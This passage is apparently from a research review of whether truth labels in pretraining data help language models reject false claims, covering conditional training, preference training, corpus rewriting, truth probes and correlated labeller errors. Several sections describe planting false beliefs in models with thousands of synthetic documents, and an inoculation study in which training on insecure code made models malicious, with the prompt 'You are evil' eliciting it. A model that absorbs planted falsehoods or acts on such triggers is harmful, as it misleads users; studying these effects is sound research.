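| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

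To complete an unlabelled sentence, a model has to infer the grammar from the opening words and then follow its rules. A full label identifies the grammar, so the model gets less practice at inferring it. Higuchi and colleagues tested this explanation by training simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models that had trained with three or five choices revealed. After 50 or 100 tokens, the difference between these models and the one trained without labels had largely disappeared.

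The models' average loss on unlabelled text was almost identical, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

These results are compatible with MeCo's. Most of MeCo's tests put five worked examples before each question, which gave the model a long prompt. MeCo also used text without addresses only at the end of training. When Gao and colleagues mixed that text in throughout training, the improvement over ordinary pretraining fell from 1.0 to 0.7 points.

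For truth labels, the risky case is a short question with no label, such as "Who built the bridge?" The developer can avoid it by always supplying the label "True:". A simple true-or-false label is also most like the table row with one choice revealed, where short prompts did little harm on average. Labels that add a date, a source and a probability might do more harm. However, these results come from a small model completing artificial sentences, so they are only a rough guide to how a large model answers questions.

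### Training on right and wrong answers

Another way to use reliable facts is to train the model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that models get many rare facts wrong because common facts crowd them out. If a corpus mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones, the model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. Every sentence in that corpus could be true, so truth labels would not solve the problem.

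PretrainRL starts with questions whose answers are known. It has the model produce many likely answers to each question, removes the correct one, and collects the wrong answers that come up most often for that type of question. It then pairs the correct answer with five of these. For the bridge, one pair might be:

- Preferred: When does the bridge date from? 1790.
- Rejected: When does the bridge date from? Roman times.

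The training loss for each pair is −log σ(*β*(Δ<sub>right</sub> − Δ<sub>wrong</sub>)). Here Δ is the change in an answer's log probability since this training began, *β* scales the difference between the two changes, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. This can happen even when both answers become less probable, as long as the wrong one's probability falls by a larger factor. PretrainRL therefore adds the ordinary pretraining loss on the right answer.

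The difference was large on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, began at 13.1% accuracy. Training on the pairs alone lowered this to 9.7%, ordinary training on the correct answers raised it to 30.0%, and the combination raised it to 37.7%. The combination also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 19.4% to 63.4%.

The fall to 9.7% matters for any method that works by making false statements less likely. A model that stops calling the bridge Roman may give another wrong date. It also needs the correct date, which a "false" label does not provide.

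PretrainRL is extra training for models that have already finished most of their pretraining. Its training facts come from the same collections as its tests, so the scores mainly measure how well a model memorises the answers it is given. After this training, Qwen3-4B's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 71.8% to 66.1%, though its score on competition mathematics rose from 14.5% to 17.2%.

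The method would suit a small set of carefully checked facts, especially ones that models often get wrong. It depends heavily on those facts being right.

### Rewriting the corpus

A developer could also correct the text before training a model on it. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, said that a new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". The Decoder reported that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite* (Ngo, 2025) quotes Musk's reason, that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

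Musk described the procedure at a conference that September. Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected version. Fortune (2025) presents this as part of answering users' questions, while TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents it as a way to clean up training data.

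The visible result was Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025. Musk said the company had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that many articles were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia. Where the two encyclopedias differed, Grokipedia was less reliable and had worse sources.

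None of these reports shows that xAI trained a model on rewritten text. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI did not disclose Grok 4's training data at launch. Grokipedia is therefore some evidence about how good Grok's corrections were in 2025, but not about what a model learns from them.

Unlike a label, rewriting can supply the correct date or add the missing facts to a passage that misleads by omission. But it takes more compute, because a model has to write the new text in full, while a labeller writes one word per claim. It also hides the rewriter's mistakes. If the rewriter replaces "The bridge dates from 1790" with "The bridge is Roman", the new model is trained only on the false sentence. A wrong label would leave the original sentence in the corpus, where a better labeller could correct the label later. There is also no obvious way to rewrite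 a claim that nobody can check, whereas a labeller can mark it "unknown".

### From offensive words to false claims

None of these experiments pretrained a large model on labels for true and false claims. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, describes models with 3 to 20 billion parameters that had extra training on tagged documents. But the tags described the documents' content, not their truth, and Rallio reports no measurements.

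Some of the results should still carry over to truth labels, because they depend little on what the labels mean. A model can learn from text without imitating it when the label is absent or set to "true", and sentence labels probably give more control than document labels. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because falsehood differs from toxicity in ways that affect both the labeller and the model.

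Toxic language, unlike a wrong date, is usually recognisable from the sentence alone. A small classifier can detect it with little compute, and a small language model can learn its signs from the labels. Style errors in code are even easier to detect, since a program can find them by applying fixed rules.

Popular misconceptions are also much more common, relative to the correct statement, than toxic remarks are in ordinary text. Conditional training changes the probability of each sentence according to Bayes' rule:

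P(sentence | "true") = P("true" | sentence) × P(sentence) / P("true")

Suppose that, without labels, a model would call the bridge Roman 95% of the time and correctly date it to 1790 the other 5%, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the false answer. Suppose also that the labeller marks 90% of the correct statements and 20% of the false ones "true", with random errors. A "true" label then divides the odds by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), to about 4.2 to 1. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would still call the bridge Roman 81% of the time after the label "True:".

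Even if the label divided the odds of the false answer by 13, about as much as in the toxicity experiment, the model would still give that answer about 59% of the time. The labeller would have to mark fewer than 5% of the false statements "true" to bring this below half. Filtering has the same problem, because deleting everything not marked "true" would leave the same proportions in the text. If the labeller trusted the guidebooks and always got this claim wrong, either method would make the false answer certain.

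Korbak and colleagues also scored the models' output with the same tools that had labelled the training text. This is reasonable when the tool is accurate, as with a program that counts style errors. With truth labels, reusing the labeller would hide its systematic mistakes, so the developer would need to score the model on independently checked claims.

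## Whether a model disbelieves text marked false

Conditional training leaves false text in the corpus and relies on a label to stop the model from believing it. In fine-tuning, which is extra training after pretraining, such warnings have often failed. Models trained on documents that opened with a clear warning that they were false still came to believe most of the plausible claims in them. When researchers instead told a model to play along with a falsehood, it did not repeat the falsehood in its ordinary answers.

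### False documents with a warning at the top

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. Language models then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, as in pretraining.

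Some of the claims were egregious, meaning they contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Others were more plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Still others were false accounts of recent events.

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used the false facts they were taught as well as repeating them. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the belief in one test by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and in another by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns. They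 also used probes to check whether the model's activations represented the fact the way they represented true statements. Most of the planted beliefs held up well, but the egregiously false ones were fragile.

The researchers then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. The short version said the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, however, the models easily identified the warning and recognised the documents as false.

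| What came before the false text | Effect on egregious facts | Effect on more plausible facts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, in a document | Weaker belief | Little or none |
| Warning, in a chat | Weaker belief | None |
| Instruction to pretend, in a document | No belief | Weaker belief on one of the harder tests |
| Instruction to pretend, in a chat | No belief | No belief |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that, during training, models either don't use their ability to recognise a false document or use it and absorb the claims anyway. Either outcome is unsurprising, because the training objective still requires the model to predict "450°F" after the warning, and learning that figure lowers its loss. Nothing in the training text penalises the model for using the figure later, when there is no warning.

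Models can also fail to discount an unreliable source when the warning is in the prompt and no training is involved. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with a predictor's answer and a statement of how accurate the predictor was. Both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, or 0%, which is a reason to avoid that answer.

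The warnings in the table failed on claims that sound right, which are the claims where truth labels would be most useful. They worked better on the egregious claim, but a model that has already learned how gravity works hardly needs a label to reject it.

### Playing along with the falsehood

In the most successful condition, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats instead of documents. Each chat began with an instruction that described the false world, stated that it was false and told the model to pretend otherwise. The assistant's replies treated the falsehood as fact. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers.

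Their explanation is that the model learned the false replies as part of a role, separate from the way it normally answers. Another is that the model could copy the false facts from the instruction, so it had less need to memorise them. Neither explanation is complete, because the same kind of instruction gave only partial protection when placed before documents. Chats with a warning but no instruction to pretend gave even less protection, so the protection seems to need both the chat format and the role.

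A model that keeps a falsehood out of its ordinary answers may still have learned it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave maliciously in general. During training, the models had an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. Without that instruction, they very rarely showed the general malicious behaviour. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even an instruction to write secure code had some effect.

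Conditional training similarly aims to confine falsehoods to text that follows the label "False:". The results for malicious behaviour suggest that prompts merely resembling the label could also elicit falsehoods. For example, a user asking about a Roman bridge might get the false date as an answer if the prompt mentions "false claims about the bridge".

### A tag that states a fact

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted to build a model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each followed a tag stating the document's central claim. For example, a tag stating that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared came before a blog post mourning its disappearance. They excluded the tag from the loss, so the model read it but did not learn to write it. The main training set had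 526,740 rows and covered 1,025 false facts.

They tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. After 64 steps, the model believed the false facts equally at all three rates when they were in the tag. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest rate, 0.00006, but the model began to believe the facts at two and four times that rate.

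The low rate wasn't enough on its own. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on the documents alone, belief without the tag reached 56% even at the lowest rate, and 77% at the highest. Question-and-answer rows made up 5.6% of the main training set. Many of these paired an ordinary request with the original model's own answer, and had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. From these rows the model could learn how to behave when the tag did not apply, which it could not learn from the documents.

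Excluding a tag from the loss doesn't limit a belief to tagged contexts either. Slocum and colleagues put a meaningless tag before each of their false documents and excluded it from the loss. Their models brought up the planted fact less often in unrelated conversations, but still believed it when asked without the tag. Including the tag in the loss somewhat reduced belief. A model also learns to predict a truth label only if the label counts in the loss, so Dearnaley's method of reading the probability of a deceit tag requires including it.

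A tag that states a fact also helps the model predict the text in a way that a truth label does not. Suppose a document describes the hypothetical bridge as Roman. If the tag before it reads "The bridge is Roman", the model can predict "Roman" by copying from the tag. Copying works for every fact in the training set, so it is better to learn that one rule than to memorise a thousand separate facts. The label "False:" gives no hint of which false claim will follow, so to predict "Roman" the model has to memorise the connection between the bridge and the Romans, then learn to use it only after that label.

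The low leakage in the fact-tag study is therefore weaker evidence for truth labels than it first appears. Sutradhar and Roger also used about 500 documents per fact, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that planted beliefs typically emerged only with 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A popular misconception may appear on the web far more often than that.

### Learning which source to trust

A model can learn to discount text with a particular label if the rest of its training shows that such text is unreliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) gave famous people made-up aliases such as "xyz". Some training examples defined an alias, such as "xyz was Cleopatra", and others were questions and answers about it, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used for definitions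 that always agreed with the answers and the other for definitions that never did.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with no questions to check them against. The model learned more from definitions that began with the reliable string. Since both strings were meaningless, it must have learned the difference between them in the first stage. The effect was small but consistent, and stronger in larger models.

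The protection was incomplete even in the first stage, where the model partly absorbed the unreliable definitions although they led to wrong answers in the training questions. Another test skipped the first stage and replaced the strings with the plain words "is" and "is not". The model connected aliases with names better after "is" than after "is not", but the wording made no such difference to questions about the person, such as which country they had lived in.

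The position of the label also mattered. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so a label at the end of a sentence cannot affect its predictions for the rest of that sentence. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues moved the string from the beginning of the definition to the end, the difference between reliable and unreliable sources disappeared on one test and shrank on another. A truth label should therefore come before the claim, or at least before the word that makes the claim false.

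The researchers also made each string wrong about reliability for 5% of the people, as a labeller might be. The model absorbed false definitions after the reliable string more than correct ones after the unreliable string, even though the training answers contradicted the string in both cases. A model that has learned to trust labels may follow a wrong label even when other evidence contradicts it.

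*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) attributes results like these to the model inferring which source is reliable, since that would explain the answers it sees later. On this view, Slocum and colleagues' warnings failed partly because nothing else in the training data supported them. This may also explain why it made no difference whether they attributed their false documents to well-known experts, invented experts or nobody.

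Training on the correction as well as the warning has produced better results. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, collected 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers, marked each one false and paired it with a correction. These pairs made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary questions and answers. Across four models, average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%.

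This training teaches the model to correct or reject a false claim, whereas training on Slocum and colleagues' documents taught it to continue one. The learned behaviour partly carried over to new subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of false health claims and an average of 65.2% of false claims about politics and science.

However, Raza and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, not with a model trained on the corrections alone, so the false claims may have contributed little. All 200 test claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

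### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Asking a model directly about a false claim can miss some of the damage from training on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on unlabelled false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained other models on the same text with the true capitals. In a guessing game with eight city cards, a program then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and picked the card that best fitted the answers.

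After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Results from direct questions can therefore overstate how much a false belief affects what a model does.

The opposite error, in which a model passes a direct test but still chooses the false answer in use, is more dangerous for a developer. With 500 statements per country, a model with half a billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases would pass a direct test, but they produced 26 of the 63 games in which false training turned a correct choice into the false capital. The true capital's lead over the false one, measured in log probability per token, had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15, just enough for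 the model to prefer it in a direct comparison.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 summaries and briefings from models trained on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 included the figure of 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

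Later correction didn't always repair the damage. In one version of the capitals experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. The researchers then trained the models on the true capitals until the models preferred the true capitals in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they often do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

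These experiments used no labels, so they cannot show whether a label would have prevented the damage. But they show that a correct answer about the bridge's date wouldn't prove that a "false" label had worked, because the model might still recommend the bridge to a tourist looking for Roman ruins.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Almost all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, and labels could be either less or more effective in pretraining. Llama had already learned a great deal when Slocum and colleagues trained it, which probably helped it reject the egregious claims when they came with a warning. Early in pretraining, a model has learned too little to recognise any claim as egregious, so a warning might be even less effective.

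In a labelled corpus, though, text marked true and text marked false would disagree on many subjects. Other documents would usually support the text marked true, much as the questions about aliases supported the reliable definitions. Slocum and colleagues' models had no such examples to learn from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect, but only weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on artificial statements about numbers. Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments measured what a model writes rather than what it believes, so they don't show whether a model would disbelieve text marked false.

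People would also use the trained model differently under Trott's proposal. Slocum and colleagues mostly asked questions with no label, whereas Trott would keep the label set to "true" while the model answers. In the closest test, Slocum and colleagues told the model to ignore its false training and answer from common sense, which lowered its belief in the false claims only slightly. But their training documents contained no examples of what should follow such an instruction, whereas a labelled corpus would contain many examples of what follows "True:".

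The learning rates don't carry over directly to pretraining, because Sutradhar and Roger trained a small set of added weights, while pretraining changes every weight in the model. But in pretraining too, stronger training can probably spread a belief to unlabelled contexts without improving the model's behaviour when the label is present. A developer should therefore measure belief without the label at several points during training.

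### Labelling false text or removing it

If a model doesn't need a false claim, removing the claim from the training data is safer than marking it false. The model can't learn a claim from text it isn't trained on, and removal doesn't depend on anyone supplying the right label later. It is also better to decide before training than to rely on correcting the model afterwards, given the results in the capitals game.

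Deleting every claim that the hypothetical checker flagged would remove a tenth of the true claims. Most of them probably appear elsewhere in the corpus, but a rare one, such as the archive's date for the bridge, could be lost. Labelling it "false" might be almost as bad, because a model that relies on the labels would discount it. The developer should therefore delete only claims that the checker is very confident are false.

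Some falsehoods are worth keeping in the training data because some users will believe them. A model that has never read that the bridge is Roman can't explain to a tourist why the guidebook is wrong. The best text for this purpose mentions the error and corrects it, as in "Guidebooks call the bridge Roman, but the builder's accounts date it to 1790." That sentence is true, so it can carry a "true" label. If a page quotes a false claim to refute it, the developer could also keep the quotation but exclude it from the loss. The model could then use the quotation to understand the refutation without being trained to write the false claim.

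Labelling false text makes most sense when there is so much of it that deleting it would also remove useful material, such as grammar, style or facts in the same documents. The label should come before the claim, and the corpus should include text marked true on the same subjects. The developer should train a comparison model with the false text removed. If the model trained on the labelled text makes more false statements or worse decisions than the comparison model when the label is missing, the extra text has to be valuable enough to justify the difference.

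## Truth or majority opinion

A language model can develop an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones without seeing any truth labels. But in the experiments that explain how this happens, "true" means the most common answer or the one that experts accept. Following the majority works well when people form their opinions independently, but web pages and language models often share mistakes.

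### A truth signal without labels

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the internal activations that Llama 2 models produced for simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

The signal isn't just a measure of how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes that learned to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some statements where truth and probability conflict. Truth probes also have trouble with negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain statements at an early layer gets negated statements almost exactly backwards,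 although a probe at a middle layer does well on both kinds.

Marks and Tegmark point out that they could not tell whether their probes responded to truth or to common belief, because they used only uncontroversial statements. Telling the two apart requires statements on which common belief is wrong.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested probes on false claims that people used to believe, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After Llama 3.3 70B was trained to play historical figures, these claims averaged 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, so they already scored about 0.38 without the training. The scores may partly reflect how often people have asserted a claim, but these claims may also be harder to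 judge than the average falsehood.

### Recognising reliable writers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how such a signal could arise. Some writers are usually accurate, and their texts share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The paper calls this shared pattern a persona. A model that recognises this group of writers can better predict what each member will write, even on subjects where it hasn't read that member before.

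They tested the idea on Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. A probe given only Alpaca's activations on a TruthfulQA question could predict somewhat better than chance whether the model's answer would be truthful. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with the training questions. Human judges rated 58.0% of its answers truthful, up from 31.7% before fine-tuning. Training on ordinary quiz questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement.

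Answering "no" more often could explain some of the gain on TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error.

The stronger evidence comes from artificial arithmetic data. Each symbol had a "true" meaning and a "false" one, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with its writer's name. In one version of the data, some writers used nearly all the symbols correctly and others used nearly all of them incorrectly. In the other version, each writer was right about some symbols and wrong about others, so no group was generally reliable.

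Joshi and colleagues trained a small model on each version, including new writers who never used one of the symbols, and tested what it predicted those writers would put after that symbol. In the version with a reliable group, the model predicted that a writer who was accurate about the other symbols would be accurate about this one too. In the version without such a group, it predicted false answers even for the most accurate new writer, because the most similar writer in its training data had used the symbol incorrectly.

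Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the activations of the model trained with a reliable group, whichever writer it was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. If large models do the same, training on truth labels might only need to change which answer is selected, which would take less training than teaching new facts. Joshi and colleagues mention that a few annotations from fact-checking sites might already help models to group accurate statements together.

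"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" defines truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in the subject accept. A model that had perfectly learned the paper's truthful persona, a group of writers who tend to produce truthful text, would therefore repeat the experts' mistakes. It might also identify the group by its style.

### What a model gains by tracking truth

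*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* calculates how much a model gains by working out whether a text is accurate. Each example in its toy world has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in the four tokens "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". A hidden truth bit determines whether both attributes are correct or both are drawn at random from a long list.

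Suppose 90% of the examples are accurate. A model that ignores the hidden bit does best by always giving the correct second attribute a 90% chance. Its loss is then 0.15 bits higher on accurate examples than if it were certain, and 3.32 bits higher on the others than if it spread its prediction over the whole list. The average increase is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

A model can avoid this cost by checking whether the first attribute is correct. If ρ is the share of accurate examples and the list is very long, the saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

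*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This saving is 1 bit when half the examples are accurate, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Even the smallest saving was enough for a linear truth signal to appear in practice. With 99% accurate examples, a one-layer model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps, and the signal appeared suddenly after about 7,500.

A real model's predictions also depend on the accuracy of the preceding text. Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its activations towards those typical of true statements raised the probability again.

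In the toy world, however, the "correct" attribute is the most frequent one for its subject. If most pages describe the bridge as Roman and the county archive correctly dates it to 1790, a model that learned in this way would treat "Roman" as correct and "1790" as a sign of an unreliable page. It would then become less confident about what came next on the archive's page.

The paper's evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. It uses annotations of about 71,000 events mentioned in news articles, of which 2.1% were labelled "certainly false". Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. But an event gets this label when the article says it didn't happen. In "The council did not sell the bridge", the sale is labelled false even if the sentence is true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, not that errors do. Errors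 plausibly cluster too, since some websites are much less accurate than others.

The signal may also appear and disappear during training. Wen and colleagues observed models switching between what is true and what sounds true while scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. A developer who finds a good truth signal in one snapshot of a model would have to check for it again in the next.

### When right and wrong answers are equally common

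Frequency can't explain a preference for the truth when the right and wrong answers are equally common. To test this case, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

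The usual test of preference overstates how much a model prefers correct solutions, because it compares the correct solution with only one incorrect solution. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, about the average here, and a model has learned only that half of all answers are correct. It gives the correct answer 50% of the probability and divides the other 50% among the wrong ones, so each gets about 4%. The correct answer is then much more probable than any single wrong answer, even though the model doesn't prefer it to the wrong answers as a group.

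Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong answer that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong answer))

A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%. In the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, the correct answer had a share of 59.0% against random errors. Its share rose to 77.6% when it was compared only with the wrong answer that had appeared in training, and the model ranked it above that wrong answer in 87.4% of pairs. The usual test thus made the model's preference for the correct answer, measured as the excess above 50%, look three or four times as large as it was.

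Smaller models scored below 50%, but they hadn't learned the arithmetic well, so they also gave a lot of probability to answers they had never seen. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they favoured errors.

When the false solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which made them more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, so the models showed essentially no preference.

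Another experiment used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and varied how the wrong answers in the corpus were chosen. In the "learnable pattern", each wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which amount.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer, lowest to highest across five model sizes |
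|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| By a learnable pattern | 43.1% to 44.7% |

At one model size, 474 million parameters, making the errors learnable moved the share from about 5 points above neutral to about 7 points below it. But when the correct answer was compared only with the wrong answer that fit the error pattern, it still had 65.1% of the probability. The models may have become less sure of the arithmetic in general rather than adopting the false pattern, and the saved results are not enough to tell which happened.

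Krestnikov originally proposed that models prefer the truth because it compresses better. Correct mathematics follows a few rules, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so a false system should get less probability the longer it takes to describe. The main evidence was that adding a second false rule raised the model's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. But the second rule had only divided the same probability between two wrong answers. When all the wrong answers were counted together, the correct answer's share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

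Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description. Another experiment designed to test that claim failed in the same way. That experiment also produced an exception to the main result: with a single false rule, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 55.6% of the time. Predictable errors generally do more harm than random ones in these experiments, but nobody has explained exactly which errors a model will resist.

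### Labels that share one mistake

A labeller who always trusts guidebooks makes the kind of error that these models didn't filter out. A model that copies this error fits the labels better, and judging by Krestnikov's results, training may have no general bias towards the truth to counteract this.

When the false rule was more common than the correct one, models usually preferred the false solution. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule and the rest were correct, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. If four labellers follow the guidebooks and one follows the archive, adding the archive's labels to the mixture probably won't be enough to make the model favour them. The developer would have to give them more weight or remove the others.

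Several labellers with different weaknesses should help more, because their errors depend less on any one rule. But the benefit is smaller for true-or-false labels than for full answers. Labellers who get the bridge's date wrong can split their votes among many dates, whereas those who mislabel a true claim all vote "false".

These experiments used isolated problems and small models, so a large model may do better. Text about Roman engineering or the town's history might contradict the guidebooks, and a model that connected the facts could detect the contradiction. But Krestnikov got much the same result after consistently changing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example by turning every "France" into "Japan". The models showed no preference for the originals.

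### Condorcet's theorem

Majority opinion can be excellent evidence of the truth. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows.

If three labellers each judge 70% of claims correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the labellers copy one another, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single labeller.

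The theorem also works in reverse. When independent voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

| Independent voters | Majority right if each voter is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | About 2% |

This problem may not show up in a labeller's average accuracy. Suppose three labellers never communicate, but all get the same 70% of claims right and get the other 30% wrong because of the same misconceptions. Their majority is right 70% of the time, as if they had copied one another. Shared evidence can therefore make labellers' votes dependent even when they work alone.

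A majority's chance of being right depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)<sup>*d*</sup>), where *p* is each voter's chance of being right, *q* is 1 − *p* and *d* is the difference in votes. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of eight to six has an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as two votes to none.

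That formula assumes a claim is equally likely to be true or false before the vote. If only 5% of claims are false, and two independent labellers who are each right 70% of the time both call a claim false, the probability that it is false is only about 22%.

### Labellers that make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine language models from seven families fall short of independence. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli's estimate of the number of independent votes they were worth is

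effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With *r* at 0.39, nine models were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The answer counted as right was itself the majority view of 100 people, so these figures measure agreement with human opinion.

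Other panels did no better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in truthfulness from polling models, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer.

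Voting helps on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models choose among 12 candidate solutions to reasoning problems. On every benchmark with room for improvement, their consensus beat every other selection method that didn't use the correct answers. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors. Choosing models for their accuracy may make their errors less varied, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

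For truth labels, the worst case is two labellers accepting the same false claim, since no disagreement warns the developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability of this as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

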